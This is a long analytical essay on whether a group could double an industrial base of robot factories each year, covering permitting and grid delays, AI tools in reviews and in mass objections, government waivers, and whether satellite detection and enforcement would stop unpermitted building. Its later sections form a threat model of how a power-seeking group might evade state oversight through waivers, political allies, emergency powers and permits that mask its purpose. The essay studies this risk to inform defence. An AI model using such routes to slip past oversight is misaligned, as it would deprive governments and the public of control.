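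US federal agencies complete about 127 environmental impact statements a year, for projects of every kind. If every robot plant needed one, this single builder would need that many in its eighth year. Most factories on dry private land don't need one, so the total doesn't cap factory construction in general, but it shows how small a review system can be when few projects use it.

Grid operators can study more projects by grouping them. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) reports that its first transition cycle began with 306 projects, and first-phase studies took an average of 120 days. By the third phase, only 130 projects remained, but studies took an average of 152 days. Later studies are more detailed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that an operator can study many more projects as a group without taking proportionately longer.

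Projects still face long delays after they have been studied. According to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources*, PJM has reviewed about 160 GW of proposed generation since it began its transition, and projects totalling about 46 GW have signed agreements. In 2025 it connected about 2.1 GW, nearly all of it solar. The 32 robot plants would need almost that much power, supplied more reliably than solar farms alone can manage. PJM attributes delays after the studies to permitting, supply chains and financing, which it does not control.

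When capacity is short, grid operators decide which projects go first. *Interconnection Queue Rationing Reforms*, by the power-sector consultancy Grid Strategies, describes special routes that PJM, SPP and MISO (the operator for much of the Midwest) have created for power plants they consider urgent. PJM's newer fast track takes at most ten projects a year. A cap like this need not stop growth if projects can be larger, since a plant ten times the size still takes one place in the queue. Shanghai already lets similar projects share an approval. But a bigger plant needs more land and power in one place, and is more likely to need the longest reviews.

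Agencies can also hire more staff, but probably not fast enough to double their capacity every year. Software capacity could grow that fast, so AI matters more for how many applications an agency can handle than for how long it spends on each.

### AI in reviews, grid studies and objections

In the best measurement so far, AI's help with environmental reviews is modest. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, worked with OpenAI to test whether coding agents could write sections of environmental impact statements. Its *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes 102 test cases taken from published statements. The agents had to find facts in several documents, follow detailed instructions and revise their drafts. They did well but still needed human oversight. According to OpenAI, the 19 experts involved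 estimated that such agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time.

Even if drafting took up the entire median review, which lasted 2.2 years in 2024, a 15% saving would shorten it by only four months. The experts were judging agents from before June 2026, so current agents can probably save more. Hearings, consultation periods and field surveys would take as long as before. The laboratory also plans tools to help companies prepare applications faster, which would increase the number that agencies receive.

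English planning officers are testing an AI tool that could free time for larger projects. *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), from MHCLG, the ministry responsible for planning, describes a prototype by Google DeepMind and the AI company Faculty that finds the policies and constraints relevant to an application. The ministry wants to cut the time for decisions on home extensions and similar work from eight weeks to four, with an officer still making each decision. These applications take up about 70% of an officer's workload. If the tool also halved the hours they need, the share of time left for everything else, including factories, would rise from 30% to 65%. Testing began in May 2026 with three councils, and these savings have not yet been shown.

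Automation could shorten grid studies more, because so much of the work is computation. PJM already reviews applications with an AI tool from Tapestry, a Google spinout. pv magazine's *More than 67 GW storage, 14 GW solar seek interconnection* (2026) reports that PJM still expects the whole process to take one to two years, while the non-profit RMI thinks automation software could complete the studies in as little as ten days. The average system study times for the three phases of PJM's first transition cycle add up to 455 days, which would fall to 30 if each study took ten days.

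Developers would still need time after each study to decide whether to continue, and they would want to check a result that could cost them millions of dollars. Grid Strategies' *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* calls for automated studies that are transparent enough for customers to trust and repeat. If operators manage that, the number of studies they can run may stop being a limit. Lines, substations and power plants would then be the limit, because software cannot supply them.

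Opponents can also use AI, and already do so cheaply. The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* describes a British service that reads a planning application and writes objections and speeches for £45. The service's co-founder argues that it helps residents who cannot afford planning consultants. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, a critical newsletter article, reports that one resident sent more than 500 apparently AI-written emails about a single housing scheme in the Midlands. They included an error-filled 160-page report on a 35-page transport statement.

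English officers give a point the same weight whether they receive it once or 500 times, but they have to read and record every submission, so the emails take up their time even when the objections are worthless. Other parts of British government have the same problem. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of Guardian reporting, cites an association of local-government lawyers who say that most complaints are now ten times as long as before.

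*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the widest survey of the problem. It covers 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests, including comments on German environmental assessments and English local plans. The survey cannot show that AI caused the surges, and some began before ChatGPT existed. The strain so far has been moderate, and the countermeasures seem to work. German authorities, for example, have dismissed comments in batches. In 21 of the cases, governments responded with their own AI tools.

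One such tool sorts responses to English local plans. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that the tool was useful for large volumes of responses but could not replace officers' expertise. Governments can also invite fewer comments. The US Interior Department's new rule on environmental reviews does this, according to a law-school expert quoted in E&E News' *Interior claws back NEPA regs*.

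For now, objectors have probably gained more from AI than builders have. They can already add to an officer's work in minutes, while most tools to help officers are still in trials. That advantage may not last, because AI is especially good at summarising long, repetitive text. Objectors would gain a more lasting advantage from finding real mistakes. An AI system that read a 1,700-page impact statement overnight and found a missing consultation would help them more than 500 emails would, since a court can act on a legal error. Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing a sharp rise since 2022 in the share of American federal court cases that people bring or defend without a lawyer. But the builder and the agency could run the same check before publishing the statement, and judges now defer more to agencies on environmental reviews.

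AI would also make it easy for the builder to write 32 applications, or 3,200, and speculators could do the same. Schmitz and colleagues find that governments can respond to such surges in applications most quickly with fees, identity checks and limits on how many requests each applicant can make. These measures would barely affect a company that wants one factory. But a limit of ten applications a year would hold the owner of the robot plant to ten new plants a year, even if the authorities approved every one overnight.

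## When governments lift the requirements, and for whom

A government that wants factories badly enough can lift limits on applications and shorten or skip reviews. Binder expects rivalry between states to push governments to do this. The United States and Germany have both lifted requirements for projects they considered urgent, and their experience gives some idea of how much time this saves and who benefits.

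### A bomber plant in 1941

According to *This Day In History*, workers began clearing trees on 28 March 1941 for Ford's B-24 bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit. *World's Largest Industrial Plant Drew Tens of Thousands to Willow Run* (Treml, 1987) dates the first bomber to 10 September 1942, more than 17 months later. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame* gives 14 months from the groundbreaking, which is hard to reconcile with those dates. Ford took another two years to reach the one bomber an hour it had promised, partly because the design kept changing.

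NEPA did not exist when Willow Run was built, so the government had little to waive and opponents had no federal environmental review to challenge in court. The plant's construction time is therefore not evidence of how much time a waiver saves.

The war also brought a new permission requirement. In April 1942 the War Production Board, which controlled scarce materials, banned unauthorised construction that used materials or equipment needed for the war, according to *Halt Called on Non-Essential Construction* (1942). With some exceptions, a builder could not even order materials for a new project without the board's approval. The government made building harder for most people to speed up the projects it wanted, and it exempted construction for the Army and Navy.

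### Germany's gas terminals

Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced two terminals for importing liquefied natural gas. The first, at Wilhelmshaven on the North Sea, opened on 17 December, less than ten months later. Buika and Haupt give this account in IRS Aktuell (2025), a German research institute's magazine.

Germany's parliament passed a law in May 2022 to speed up liquefied natural gas terminals at named sites. It let authorities skip the environmental impact assessment in some cases and cut public participation to two weeks. Bird & Bird's *Hydrogen infrastructure on a detour*, a law firm's summary, lists six possible locations, including Lubmin on the Baltic coast and Wilhelmshaven. The terminals still needed emissions and water permits from state authorities.

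Work at Wilhelmshaven began in April or early May, before the law passed. The energy company Uniper said the state authority had approved the start at eight times its normal speed, according to Global Construction Review's *‘Free from Russia’s grip’*. If the approval took all of the roughly ten weeks after Scholz's speech, the normal procedure would have taken about 18 months, so Uniper saved up to 16 months. This estimate is generous because some of those weeks went into preparing the application.

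A factory would have been harder to finish in the same time. Wilhelmshaven's main equipment was a chartered ship that stores liquefied natural gas and turns it back into gas, so nobody had to build that part of the terminal. Companies had also planned a terminal there before the war. Most of the city council supported the project. The federal government rescued Uniper that year and came to own more than 99% of the company.

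Courts ruled on permits for Germany's new gas terminals long after the terminals had opened. In November 2024 the country's highest administrative court rejected an environmental group's challenge to the emissions permit for the Lubmin terminal, which had opened 22 months earlier. Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller successfully represents Deutsche ReGas before the Federal Administrative Court*, an account from the winning side's lawyers, calls it the first full German ruling on such a terminal. A month later the court also upheld the Wilhelmshaven terminal ship's permit to discharge chlorine into the sea, two years after that terminal had opened.

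A terminal on the island of Rügen took much longer under the same law. The energy company RWE announced it in February 2023, and about 2,500 people protested that month. The government moved a smaller version of the project to the port of Mukran and added the port to the law in July. The terminal still did not receive its operating permit until April 2024, and regular operation began that August, 18 months after the announcement. Rügen depends on tourism, and the gas market had calmed by the summer of 2023. Buika and Haupt think these differences explain much of the delay. The state's premier opposed the terminal, but the state's permitting offices had to take part in the accelerated procedure.

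### The exemption for chip plants

U.S. Congress' *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024) became law on 2 October 2024. Under it, a federal subsidy for a chip plant no longer triggers a NEPA review if any one of three conditions holds:

- The project had started by the end of 2024.
- The aid is a loan or a loan guarantee.
- Grants and other direct aid cover no more than 10% of the project's cost.

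Another provision exempts subsidised expansions on or next to a company's existing site from the longer reviews if they would no more than double the developed area or supporting infrastructure. No other provision in American law comes closer to exempting factories that double in size. A company could perhaps use the exemption several times, since each expansion would enlarge the site against which officials measure the next one.

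The law removed only the subsidy as a reason for a federal review, so a plant that fills a wetland, as Micron's does, can still need one. State environmental rules also still apply, as DIGITIMES points out.

There is no good estimate of how much time the exemption saved. Companies that had already started building had not waited for a federal review, so for them the law mostly removed the risk that a review would delay the subsidy. Congress created the subsidies in August 2022 and took almost 26 months to exempt them, about as long as the median environmental impact statement completed in 2024 took.

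The exemption also gave opponents fewer grounds to sue, because they cannot challenge a review that the government was not required to do. Bloomberg Law's *Semiconductor Plant Permit Carveouts Stoke Environmental Worries* (2024) reports the Sierra Club's concern that communities may have to rely on contracts between chip makers and the government for protection from pollution.

### American energy and data centres since 2025

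President Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025. He directed agencies to use any lawful emergency powers to speed up energy projects, according to Kranz (2026) in *One year of Trump’s “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court*. The declaration covered coal, oil, gas, nuclear power and several other sources, but left out wind, solar and batteries.

In April 2025 the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures for environmental reviews of these projects. It aimed to finish an environmental assessment in about 14 days and an environmental impact statement in about 28. Meeting the 28-day target would cut more than two years from the 2024 median, though only for the federal part of the process.

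The Energy Department used a different emergency power to keep old power plants open. By the end of 2025 it had ordered more than 3.5 GW of coal plants to run past their planned closing dates, enough in theory to supply nearly 60 robot plants. Its first order, which kept a Michigan coal plant running for 90 days, cost a net $53 million. These orders avoid the wait for a new power plant, but they apply only to existing ones.

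Fifteen states sued over the emergency permitting procedures in May 2025 (Climate Case Chart, *Washington v. Trump*). In January 2026 they added the Interior Department to the case, accusing it of illegally skipping reviews of fossil fuel projects (E&E News, *Blue states sue Interior for bypassing NEPA, ESA*). The government replied that the states could challenge individual permits instead (E&E News, *Blue states urge court not to end lawsuit against Trump energy emergency*). In October 2026 the judge was still considering whether to dismiss the case (Law360, *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions*).

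The administration blocked some energy projects while speeding up others. In August 2026 a judge ordered the Pentagon to end a halt on wind projects. *Trump-nominated judge orders Pentagon to end halt on wind projects* (Patteson, 2026) describes the halt as part of a government-wide attempt to stop wind development. Another judge had found that renewable energy developers were likely to win a lawsuit over the administration's solar and wind policies (Farah, 2026, *Court rejects Trump bid to end lawsuit over solar and wind policies*).

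Data centres got their own order in July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs agencies to find or create exemptions from longer NEPA reviews and to offer federal land. It also covers factories that make things data centres depend on, such as chips, transformers and gas turbines. A project can qualify by costing at least $500 million, adding more than 100 MW of demand or protecting national security. Any one of four cabinet secretaries can also designate it. The robot plant's 60 MW would be too little to qualify on power demand, but its owner could argue that data centres depend on its robots and try to qualify under another criterion.

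The first data centre approved on federal land is near Boulder City, Nevada. The developer turned to federal land after the city voted against having the project on city land. *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (Groetzinger, 2026), a campaign group's account, reports that the Bureau of Land Management approved the project in June 2026 without a new environmental review or public comment period. The bureau instead amended its 2023 permission for a solar farm on the site.

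Environmental groups and residents appealed, and on 1 September an appeals board inside the Interior Department halted the project before construction began. The board found that the appeal was likely to succeed, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Halts Public Lands Data Center in Nevada Before Construction Begins* (2026), a statement from one of the challengers. Weeks later the bureau asked to have its approval set aside so it could reconsider the application. The project was still in dispute on 2 December, according to KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026). The bureau has received at least 16 more data-centre applications, including one for a 3,700-acre campus in Idaho.

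### What the waivers have in common

In each recent case, the government chose which sites, industries or fuels would benefit, and none of the waivers covered manufacturing in general. The permitting law of December 2026 is broader, but it mostly concerns federal decisions, which many factories don't need.

The waivers also usually left state, local or utility approvals in place. If one of those takes the longest, as the robot plant's power connection might, waiving a quicker permit would not let the plant open sooner.

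National governments can sometimes override local objections. German state offices had to process the Rügen terminal despite their premier's opposition. In August 2026 an American judge backed the federal government's restart of a pipeline that California opposed. According to Law360's *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*, the ruling is likely to encourage similar moves, though further legal fights are also likely. A government that badly wanted robot factories might therefore be able to remove local vetoes too, but it would have to be willing to confront local opponents.

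Waivers have held up better when a legislature passed them. German judges upheld permits issued under the gas-terminal law, and the chip exemption changed what NEPA requires. The Nevada approval relied on officials' reading of existing law and lasted less than three months. The Congressional Research Service notes that when an agency skips a required NEPA review, courts typically cancel its decision. The new permitting law may make such decisions harder to undo. Lavelle (2026) reports in *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight* that opponents fear the law will lock in the administration's choices on federal land.

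### Whether a small group could get one

A private group that wants a waiver usually has to ask the government for it, which reveals its plan. The group may have to disclose more than in an ordinary application, because it has to explain why its factories deserve special treatment. The government can then refuse, attach conditions or watch the group more closely. Under the data-centre order, officials can also list a qualifying project and its review schedule on a public website.

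The next president can revoke an order that a group depends on. President Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure on 14 January 2025, and President Trump revoked it six months later. A group that doubled its industrial base every year for a decade would need to keep the support of at least two American presidents, and probably more.

Still, officials who know about a factory may not see it as a threat. The group that owns it could truthfully say that it makes robots, without mentioning any plan to rival the state. A mayor or minister might see only investment and tax revenue. By the time officials became worried, the government might depend on the group's factories for weapons or electrical equipment and be reluctant to stop the group.

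Political allies would make approval even easier. Under the data-centre order, a group might need to persuade only one cabinet secretary. A group already inside the government could grant itself the waiver, so the state's power to refuse would offer no protection.

Emergency powers would suit such a group especially well. Kranz explains that the National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency, and that a declaration can give the president special powers under about 150 other legal provisions. The declaration expires after a year, but the president can renew it. Congress can end it sooner, but in practice needs a veto-proof majority. Courts can still block particular actions, but they may take too long. An industrial base that doubled every year would have grown to about 2.7 times its original size in the 17 months that the states' lawsuit had been pending, and to four times its original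 size in the two years before the German ruling on Wilhelmshaven.

A sector-wide exemption could help a group without political allies. If Congress exempted all robot factories from certain reviews, the group could use the exemption without persuading anyone that it deserved special treatment. It would still have to deal with the town and the utility, so its factories would not be secret, but they might never need a national official's approval.

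The group could also look for a more welcoming place, as the Nevada developer did when it moved from city land to federal land. Binder's argument that some government would approve the factories is strong for the industry as a whole but weaker for a group that wants independence, because the new host would also know about the factories and could tax or seize them. A small country might be easier to influence than the United States, but it would probably have fewer suppliers and less spare electricity.

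### Rivalry between states

Rivalry between countries would probably make waivers common for robot factories, especially if one country's output began to move further ahead of another's. If the number of projects doubled every year, a government could not keep deciding one by one which to exempt, so it would have reason to exempt whole classes of factory. The chip-plant law is a modest example of this.

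Governments are less likely to lift requirements for everyone. The War Production Board tightened control in 1942 because materials were scarce, and rapid growth would make land, power and equipment scarce too. A government could speed up its favoured factories by making others wait. It might also have political reasons to refuse projects that would help it compete, as the American restrictions on wind power show. A government that feared a foreign rival's factories would also have some reason to fear those of a private group at home.

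Forethought plausibly suggests that authoritarian states might have a structural advantage. China's government already controls the land and the grid, and it does not have to win local votes or persuade independent judges. It could keep requirements lifted for years, whereas German support for emergency measures weakened once the gas shortage did not occur.

But Wilhelmshaven shows that a democracy can move very quickly when people believe there is an emergency and the site is suitable. A military threat from a rival's growing industry might also convince voters that there is an emergency. An authoritarian state's advantage may therefore be greatest early on, before the danger is obvious to people in democracies.

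A private group could share the government's advantage only while the government favoured it. Tieben's steelworks had the support of local officials until the central government found out. A group that controlled an authoritarian government would not have this problem, since it could approve its own factories and few courts or elected councils could stop it.

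## Whether building without permission exposes the builder

A private group that could not get a permit or a waiver might build anyway. The case against rapid, secret growth depends on the assumption that the group would then be exposed and lose the site. But detection does not guarantee enforcement, since Elon Musk's company xAI ran dozens of gas turbines without air permits while photographers, regulators and judges all knew about them. There may also be a step between detection and enforcement, attribution of purpose, in which someone works out who controls the site and what it is for.

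### How outsiders notice a factory

A large factory is easy to see from above. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most of the world's land about every five days, and the images are free. Each pixel covers 10 metres by 10, so the robot plant's 50 hectares would fill about 5,000 pixels, enough to show farmland turning into roofs and roads. Commercial satellites can show individual machines. Thermal cameras can show whether machines are running, because nearly all of the 60 MW the plant draws ends up as heat.

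People on the ground also notice a new plant. The utility meters its load, or a gas supplier meters its fuel if it makes its own power. Drivers deliver thousands of loads of steel and concrete. Tax assessors value new buildings, and inspectors keep files on them. Neighbours see the traffic and hear the machinery. In Southaven, Mississippi, residents proposed a class action over noise from xAI's power plant, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. Robots would replace most of the workers who might talk about a site, but suppliers and neighbours would still notice it.

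Epoch AI has shown that a small team with no legal powers can learn a lot by combining such sources. Its Frontier Data Centers Hub, launched in November 2025, uses satellite images, permits and company statements to track large AI data centres. Researchers measure the cooling equipment outside each building to estimate how much power the computers can use. At launch the hub covered 13 American sites, which Epoch AI estimated held about 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide.

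Those sites were mostly well-known projects, so the hub is better evidence that outsiders can monitor a known site than that they would find an unknown one. A data centre's purpose is also easier to infer than a factory's, because its cooling equipment is distinctive, while a factory can look much like a warehouse.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in June 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines that had no air permits. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline from a non-profit legal group that opposed the project, dates aerial images showing 35 turbines to 9 April 2025. The mayor of Memphis then said that only 15 were running. On 24 April the group commissioned thermal images, which showed that more than 30 were.

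The turbines' purpose was known, but there was a dispute about whether they needed permits. Officials said an exemption let them run for up to 364 days without one. A lawyer for the group replied that no such exemption existed for turbines, and that the 364 days had passed anyway, Fortune (2025) reported in June.

Campaigners asked the county health department for an emergency shutdown and fines of $25,000 a day, according to Capacity Media's *Musk's xAI data centre allegedly running illegal gas turbines*. The county instead gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines in July 2025. The NAACP, the civil rights organisation that was threatening to sue, said xAI had already started removing temporary turbines by then, but that satellite images in June showed it had also installed three larger ones. In December the county's air pollution board voted six to one to uphold the permit, the Tri-State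 Defender reported. xAI told the television station WREG that it had decommissioned all the temporary turbines and had always complied with the law.

The images therefore corrected a false official statement within about two weeks, and may also have sped up the removal of some turbines. But xAI used unpermitted turbines for roughly a year and then received a permit.

### The same method in Southaven

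xAI's second large data centre, Colossus 2, gets power from a site in Southaven, just across the state line. Here the company told the regulator in advance. NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes a letter of 25 July 2025 in which xAI informed Mississippi's environmental agency of its plans. Four days later the agency replied that the turbines needed no permits, because each would stay on a trailer and remain for less than 12 months.

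The public found out later. *'A different set of rules'*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Floodlight, quotes a resident who knew nothing of the project until black fences went up across the street. Floodlight flew a thermal drone over the site in January 2026 and found 15 unpermitted turbines running, nearly two weeks after EPA had restated its policy that such turbines need permits.

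That statement accompanied a new federal rule on turbine emissions. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) says the rule sets lighter monitoring requirements for temporary turbines, which may stay for up to 24 months. The rule also exempts portable turbines, but according to the law firm Clark Hill, the exemption takes effect only if EPA first adopts emission standards for them. Mississippi's regulator told Floodlight that the rule did not change its decision. EPA would not answer questions about enforcement and referred Floodlight to local authorities. A former head of EPA's air enforcement said he would have expected at least a stop-work order by then.

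The NAACP gave notice in February 2026 that it intended to sue, and filed its case in April. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens bring such cases after 60 days' notice, so a builder can still be sued when a regulator refuses to act. In an April statement, *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works said EPA had still taken no action.

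Meanwhile, xAI kept adding turbines. The best record is an inventory attached to Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*, a settlement between the state and xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech. Counting its entries gives these totals:

| Date | What happened around then | Turbines on site |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | First month of installation ended | 18 |
| 13 February 2026 | NAACP gave notice of its lawsuit | 27 |
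| 14 April 2026 | An aerial photograph showed 33 turbines | 37 |
| 6 May 2026 | NAACP asked the court to halt the turbines | 54 |
| 15 July 2026 | Last turbine arrived | 69 |

The April photograph shows four fewer turbines than the inventory lists for the same day. The inventory may include turbines that had been delivered but not yet set up. The gap hardly matters to the legal case, since the NAACP calculated that 33 turbines could emit about 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, ten times the usual threshold for a major source. It would matter more to someone measuring how fast an industrial base was growing.

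The state signed the settlement on 30 July. The settlement declared that the turbines had not violated Mississippi's permitting rules, banned any more turbines after 15 July and set a retirement date for each one. The ban came after the last turbine had arrived, so it may only have recorded what the company already planned. The first retirements were due in August 2026 and the last are due in July 2027. Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, reported that some turbines could run up to five months past their original deadline.

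In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI, according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (2026). Mississippi also defended the turbines, arguing that the lawsuit threatened the state's power to regulate (Hardiman, in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*). A hearing on whether to halt the turbines did not take place on 24 August as scheduled, Webull reported.

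On 19 October the judge rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the lawsuit. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government has the power to end the lawsuit (Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the state's contrary opinion does not bind the court (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She has not yet decided on penalties or ordered xAI to stop. Fifteen months after the first turbines arrived, neither a court nor a regulator had shut one down for lacking a permit.

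### Whether exposure slowed xAI

There is little sign that the legal challenge slowed xAI. The company added 42 of its 69 turbines after the NAACP's notice and 15 after the request for an injunction. The fleet's expected output grew from about 0.5 GW to 1.7 GW between February and July 2026, enough for 28 robot plants.

Skipping the permit also saved time. MZX applied in August 2025 to build a permanent plant at the site and received the permit about seven months later, in March 2026. The first 18 temporary turbines were already powering the data centre by November 2025. If xAI had waited for the permit, it would have had no power from the site for at least four more months. The actual saving was probably much larger, because supply-chain problems then delayed some of the 41 permanent turbines.

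Exposure did have some consequences for xAI, which has had to pay lawyers and must give the state emissions tests and reports every two weeks. The temporary fleet's retirement dates could matter more. The permanent plant will produce 1.2 GW, about 0.5 GW less than the temporary fleet could in July, so xAI may need another source of power by mid-2027. The NAACP has also appealed against the permanent plant's permit, arguing that the state should have required pollution cuts elsewhere to offset the plant's emissions.

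xAI is an unusually favourable case for the builder. The state had approved its approach, the federal government wanted more AI data centres, and the company openly owned the site. The turbines were also ready-made machines on trailers. A group that built an entire factory without zoning, building permits or a friendly regulator would give officials many more reasons and opportunities to intervene. The case is good evidence that authorities may tolerate a visible violation, but poor evidence that they would tolerate any violation by anyone.

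### Fines and the value of output

Fines alone would do little to stop a productive factory. Suppose the robot plant makes 100,000 robots a year worth $30,000 each, or about $8.2 million of output a day. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation, which is about the value of four of the 274 robots the plant would make daily.

| Law | Size of fine | Amount for the robot plant | Equivalent output |
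|---|---|---|---|
| US Clean Air Act | Up to $124,426 per violation per day | $45 million a year for one violation | 5.5 days |
| EU Industrial Emissions Directive, most serious violations | Each country's maximum must be at least 3% of annual EU turnover | $90 million, if it sells everything in the EU and the maximum is 3% | 11 days |
| Chinese land law | 100–1,000 yuan per square metre | About $7–70 million | 1–9 days |
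| Chinese environmental assessment law, before the 2026 Code | 1–5% of total investment | $20–100 million | 2–12 days |

These comparisons are rough. A company's output is worth more than its profit, so a fine would hurt an ordinary company more than the last column suggests, though a group that cared mainly about growth might still pay it. An American court can also count several violations at once. If it treated each of xAI's 69 turbines as a separate daily violation, the maximum would be about $8.6 million a day. For a single violation from 1 August 2025 to 30 October 2026, the maximum is about $57 million, or 0.3% of the data centre's cost, which ABC News puts at $20 billion.

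Closure is a much greater threat than fines. If authorities shut the robot plant for six months, it would lose about 180 days of output, compared with 12 or fewer under any fine in the table. American building departments can issue stop-work orders and refuse a certificate of occupancy, and courts can order a polluting plant to stop. In Germany, authorities should normally close or remove a plant that lacks its emissions permit, and running one is a crime. Chinese officials can demolish a building on illegally occupied farmland if it conflicts with the land-use plan, or confiscate it if it does not.

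A utility can also refuse to connect an unpermitted site or cut off its power. That threat did not protect the public in Southaven, because xAI generated its own electricity there with gas turbines. A government determined to stop the turbines could still have gone to the gas supplier.

### Satellite checks in China

China searches systematically for illegal building. The natural resources ministry compares satellite images taken at different times and tells local officials where construction seems to have appeared. The officials must check each site and report whether the builder had approval. In 2016 the land ministry, using satellites and other sources, counted about 74,000 cases of illegal land use covering some 27,000 hectares. The average case covered less than 0.4 hectares, and an unapproved robot plant would be well over 100 times that size.

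Detection is therefore very likely, but enforcement starts with local officials, who may have wanted the project. The best-known enforcement failure involved luxury villas in the Qinling mountains south of Xi'an. President Xi Jinping first called for action in May 2014. Local officials reported 202 illegal villas, and building continued. Xi issued five more instructions before a central team arrived in July 2018. Officials eventually identified 1,194 villas and demolished almost all of them within months.

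The villas survived for four years after the head of state learned about them, then disappeared quickly once the central government took over. A private builder in China could not count on such a delay, because it could not predict when central officials would step in.

### Two groups that fought land-use law

Authorities can also enforce the law against a site without understanding what its owners are doing. Two religious movements came into conflict with land-use law while building their bases, and both were secretly preparing attacks.

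Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh bought a ranch of about 64,000 acres in central Oregon in 1981. The land was zoned for farming, and the group first said it planned a small agricultural commune. It soon built Rajneeshpuram, a town for several thousand people with its own airstrip, reservoir and police force. A land-use organisation, 1000 Friends of Oregon, challenged the town's incorporation, which led to years of hearings and lawsuits that made the group's size and ambitions obvious across the county.

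They did not reveal the group's biological laboratory. In 1984 some of the group's leaders wanted to take control of the county government, which made decisions about their land. To test a way of keeping other voters at home, they contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health investigators at first blamed food handlers' poor hygiene. Police found the laboratory about a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused former aides.

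Criminal and immigration cases then broke up the commune in late 1985. The land-use litigation continued until 1987, when Oregon's highest court ruled that the town, by then empty, had been lawfully incorporated. Land-use law had slowed the group and kept it under scrutiny, but it did not expose the worst crimes or close the site.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese movement, bought land in the village of Namino in 1990. Villagers opposed it, and in October police searched its premises and arrested members on suspicion of breaking land sale law. The police did not discover that Aum had tried and failed to spread botulinum toxin from trucks six months earlier. In 1994 the village agreed to pay the group 920 million yen, then about $9 million, to leave.

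By then Aum was building a plant to make the nerve agent sarin at another site, near Mount Fuji. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a land case against it, and killed eight people. Police initially suspected a resident who had reported the attack. In July neighbours of the Mount Fuji site complained of fumes. Police later tested soil there and found traces of sarin production, which a newspaper reported on 1 January 1995. Police did not raid the compound until 22 March, two days after Aum attacked the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

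At the Mount Fuji site, neighbours noticed a problem about eight months before the raid, and police had evidence of the site's purpose for several of those months. Officials were wary of acting against a registered religious organisation. They also found the evidence harder to interpret because a religious group had no obvious reason to make a nerve agent.

These cases are a biased sample because people remember them for the groups' later violence. Most people who break zoning rules want a cheaper building or a quicker start, so an official who treated every land dispute as a sign of a plot would nearly always be wrong. The cases show only that intense local scrutiny can fail to reveal a dangerous purpose, even over several years.

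### When a permit reassures officials

A fully permitted factory is as visible as an illegal one, but it may attract less suspicion. An air permit application covers emissions, and a building permit application covers structure and fire safety. Neither requires the owner to say whether it plans to double its number of factories every year. Officials who have checked the applications and approved the plant have met their legal duty and have little reason to ask more.

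Approval can also give a regulator a reason to defend the builder. Mississippi's agency had told xAI that its turbines were exempt, so the NAACP's lawsuit challenged the agency's judgement as well as the company's conduct. A real permit could have the same effect. Officials who had approved ten of a group's factories would have to admit a series of mistakes to call the eleventh a threat.

A group that complied with permit rules would still leave a detailed record of its capacity in its applications. The NAACP relied heavily on such documents in its case against xAI, including a deed, letters and consultants' updates. With similar records for every site, an analyst could add up a group's factories and see how fast they were doubling. In the United States nobody is assigned to do this, and the records are scattered among towns, states and utilities. A Chinese planning agency is in a better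 position to notice the growth because it registers industrial projects.

A group that complies with the rules can therefore hide its purpose, but it may still reveal its capacity. Revealing it protects people only if an official is looking for rapid growth.

### What exposure can achieve

Discovering that a site lacks permits helps most when someone who can close it already wants to. The missing permit gives that person a simple legal reason to act, so they don't have to prove that the site has a dangerous purpose. If officials in Oregon or Japan had found a secret factory with no permits, they could have shut it before they understood what it was for.

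Exposing the builder achieves much less when those in power are indifferent or support the builder. Citizens can sometimes sue, as the NAACP did. But as with the lawsuits over emergency waivers, a fast-growing industrial base could more than double before the case ends.

Growth during that time can also make enforcement harder. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) quotes a brief that xAI filed in October supporting the government's request to pause the NAACP's case. xAI told the appeals court that the American military relies on its AI model, Grok, "for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". A group whose factories supplied weapons or transformers could make the same argument.
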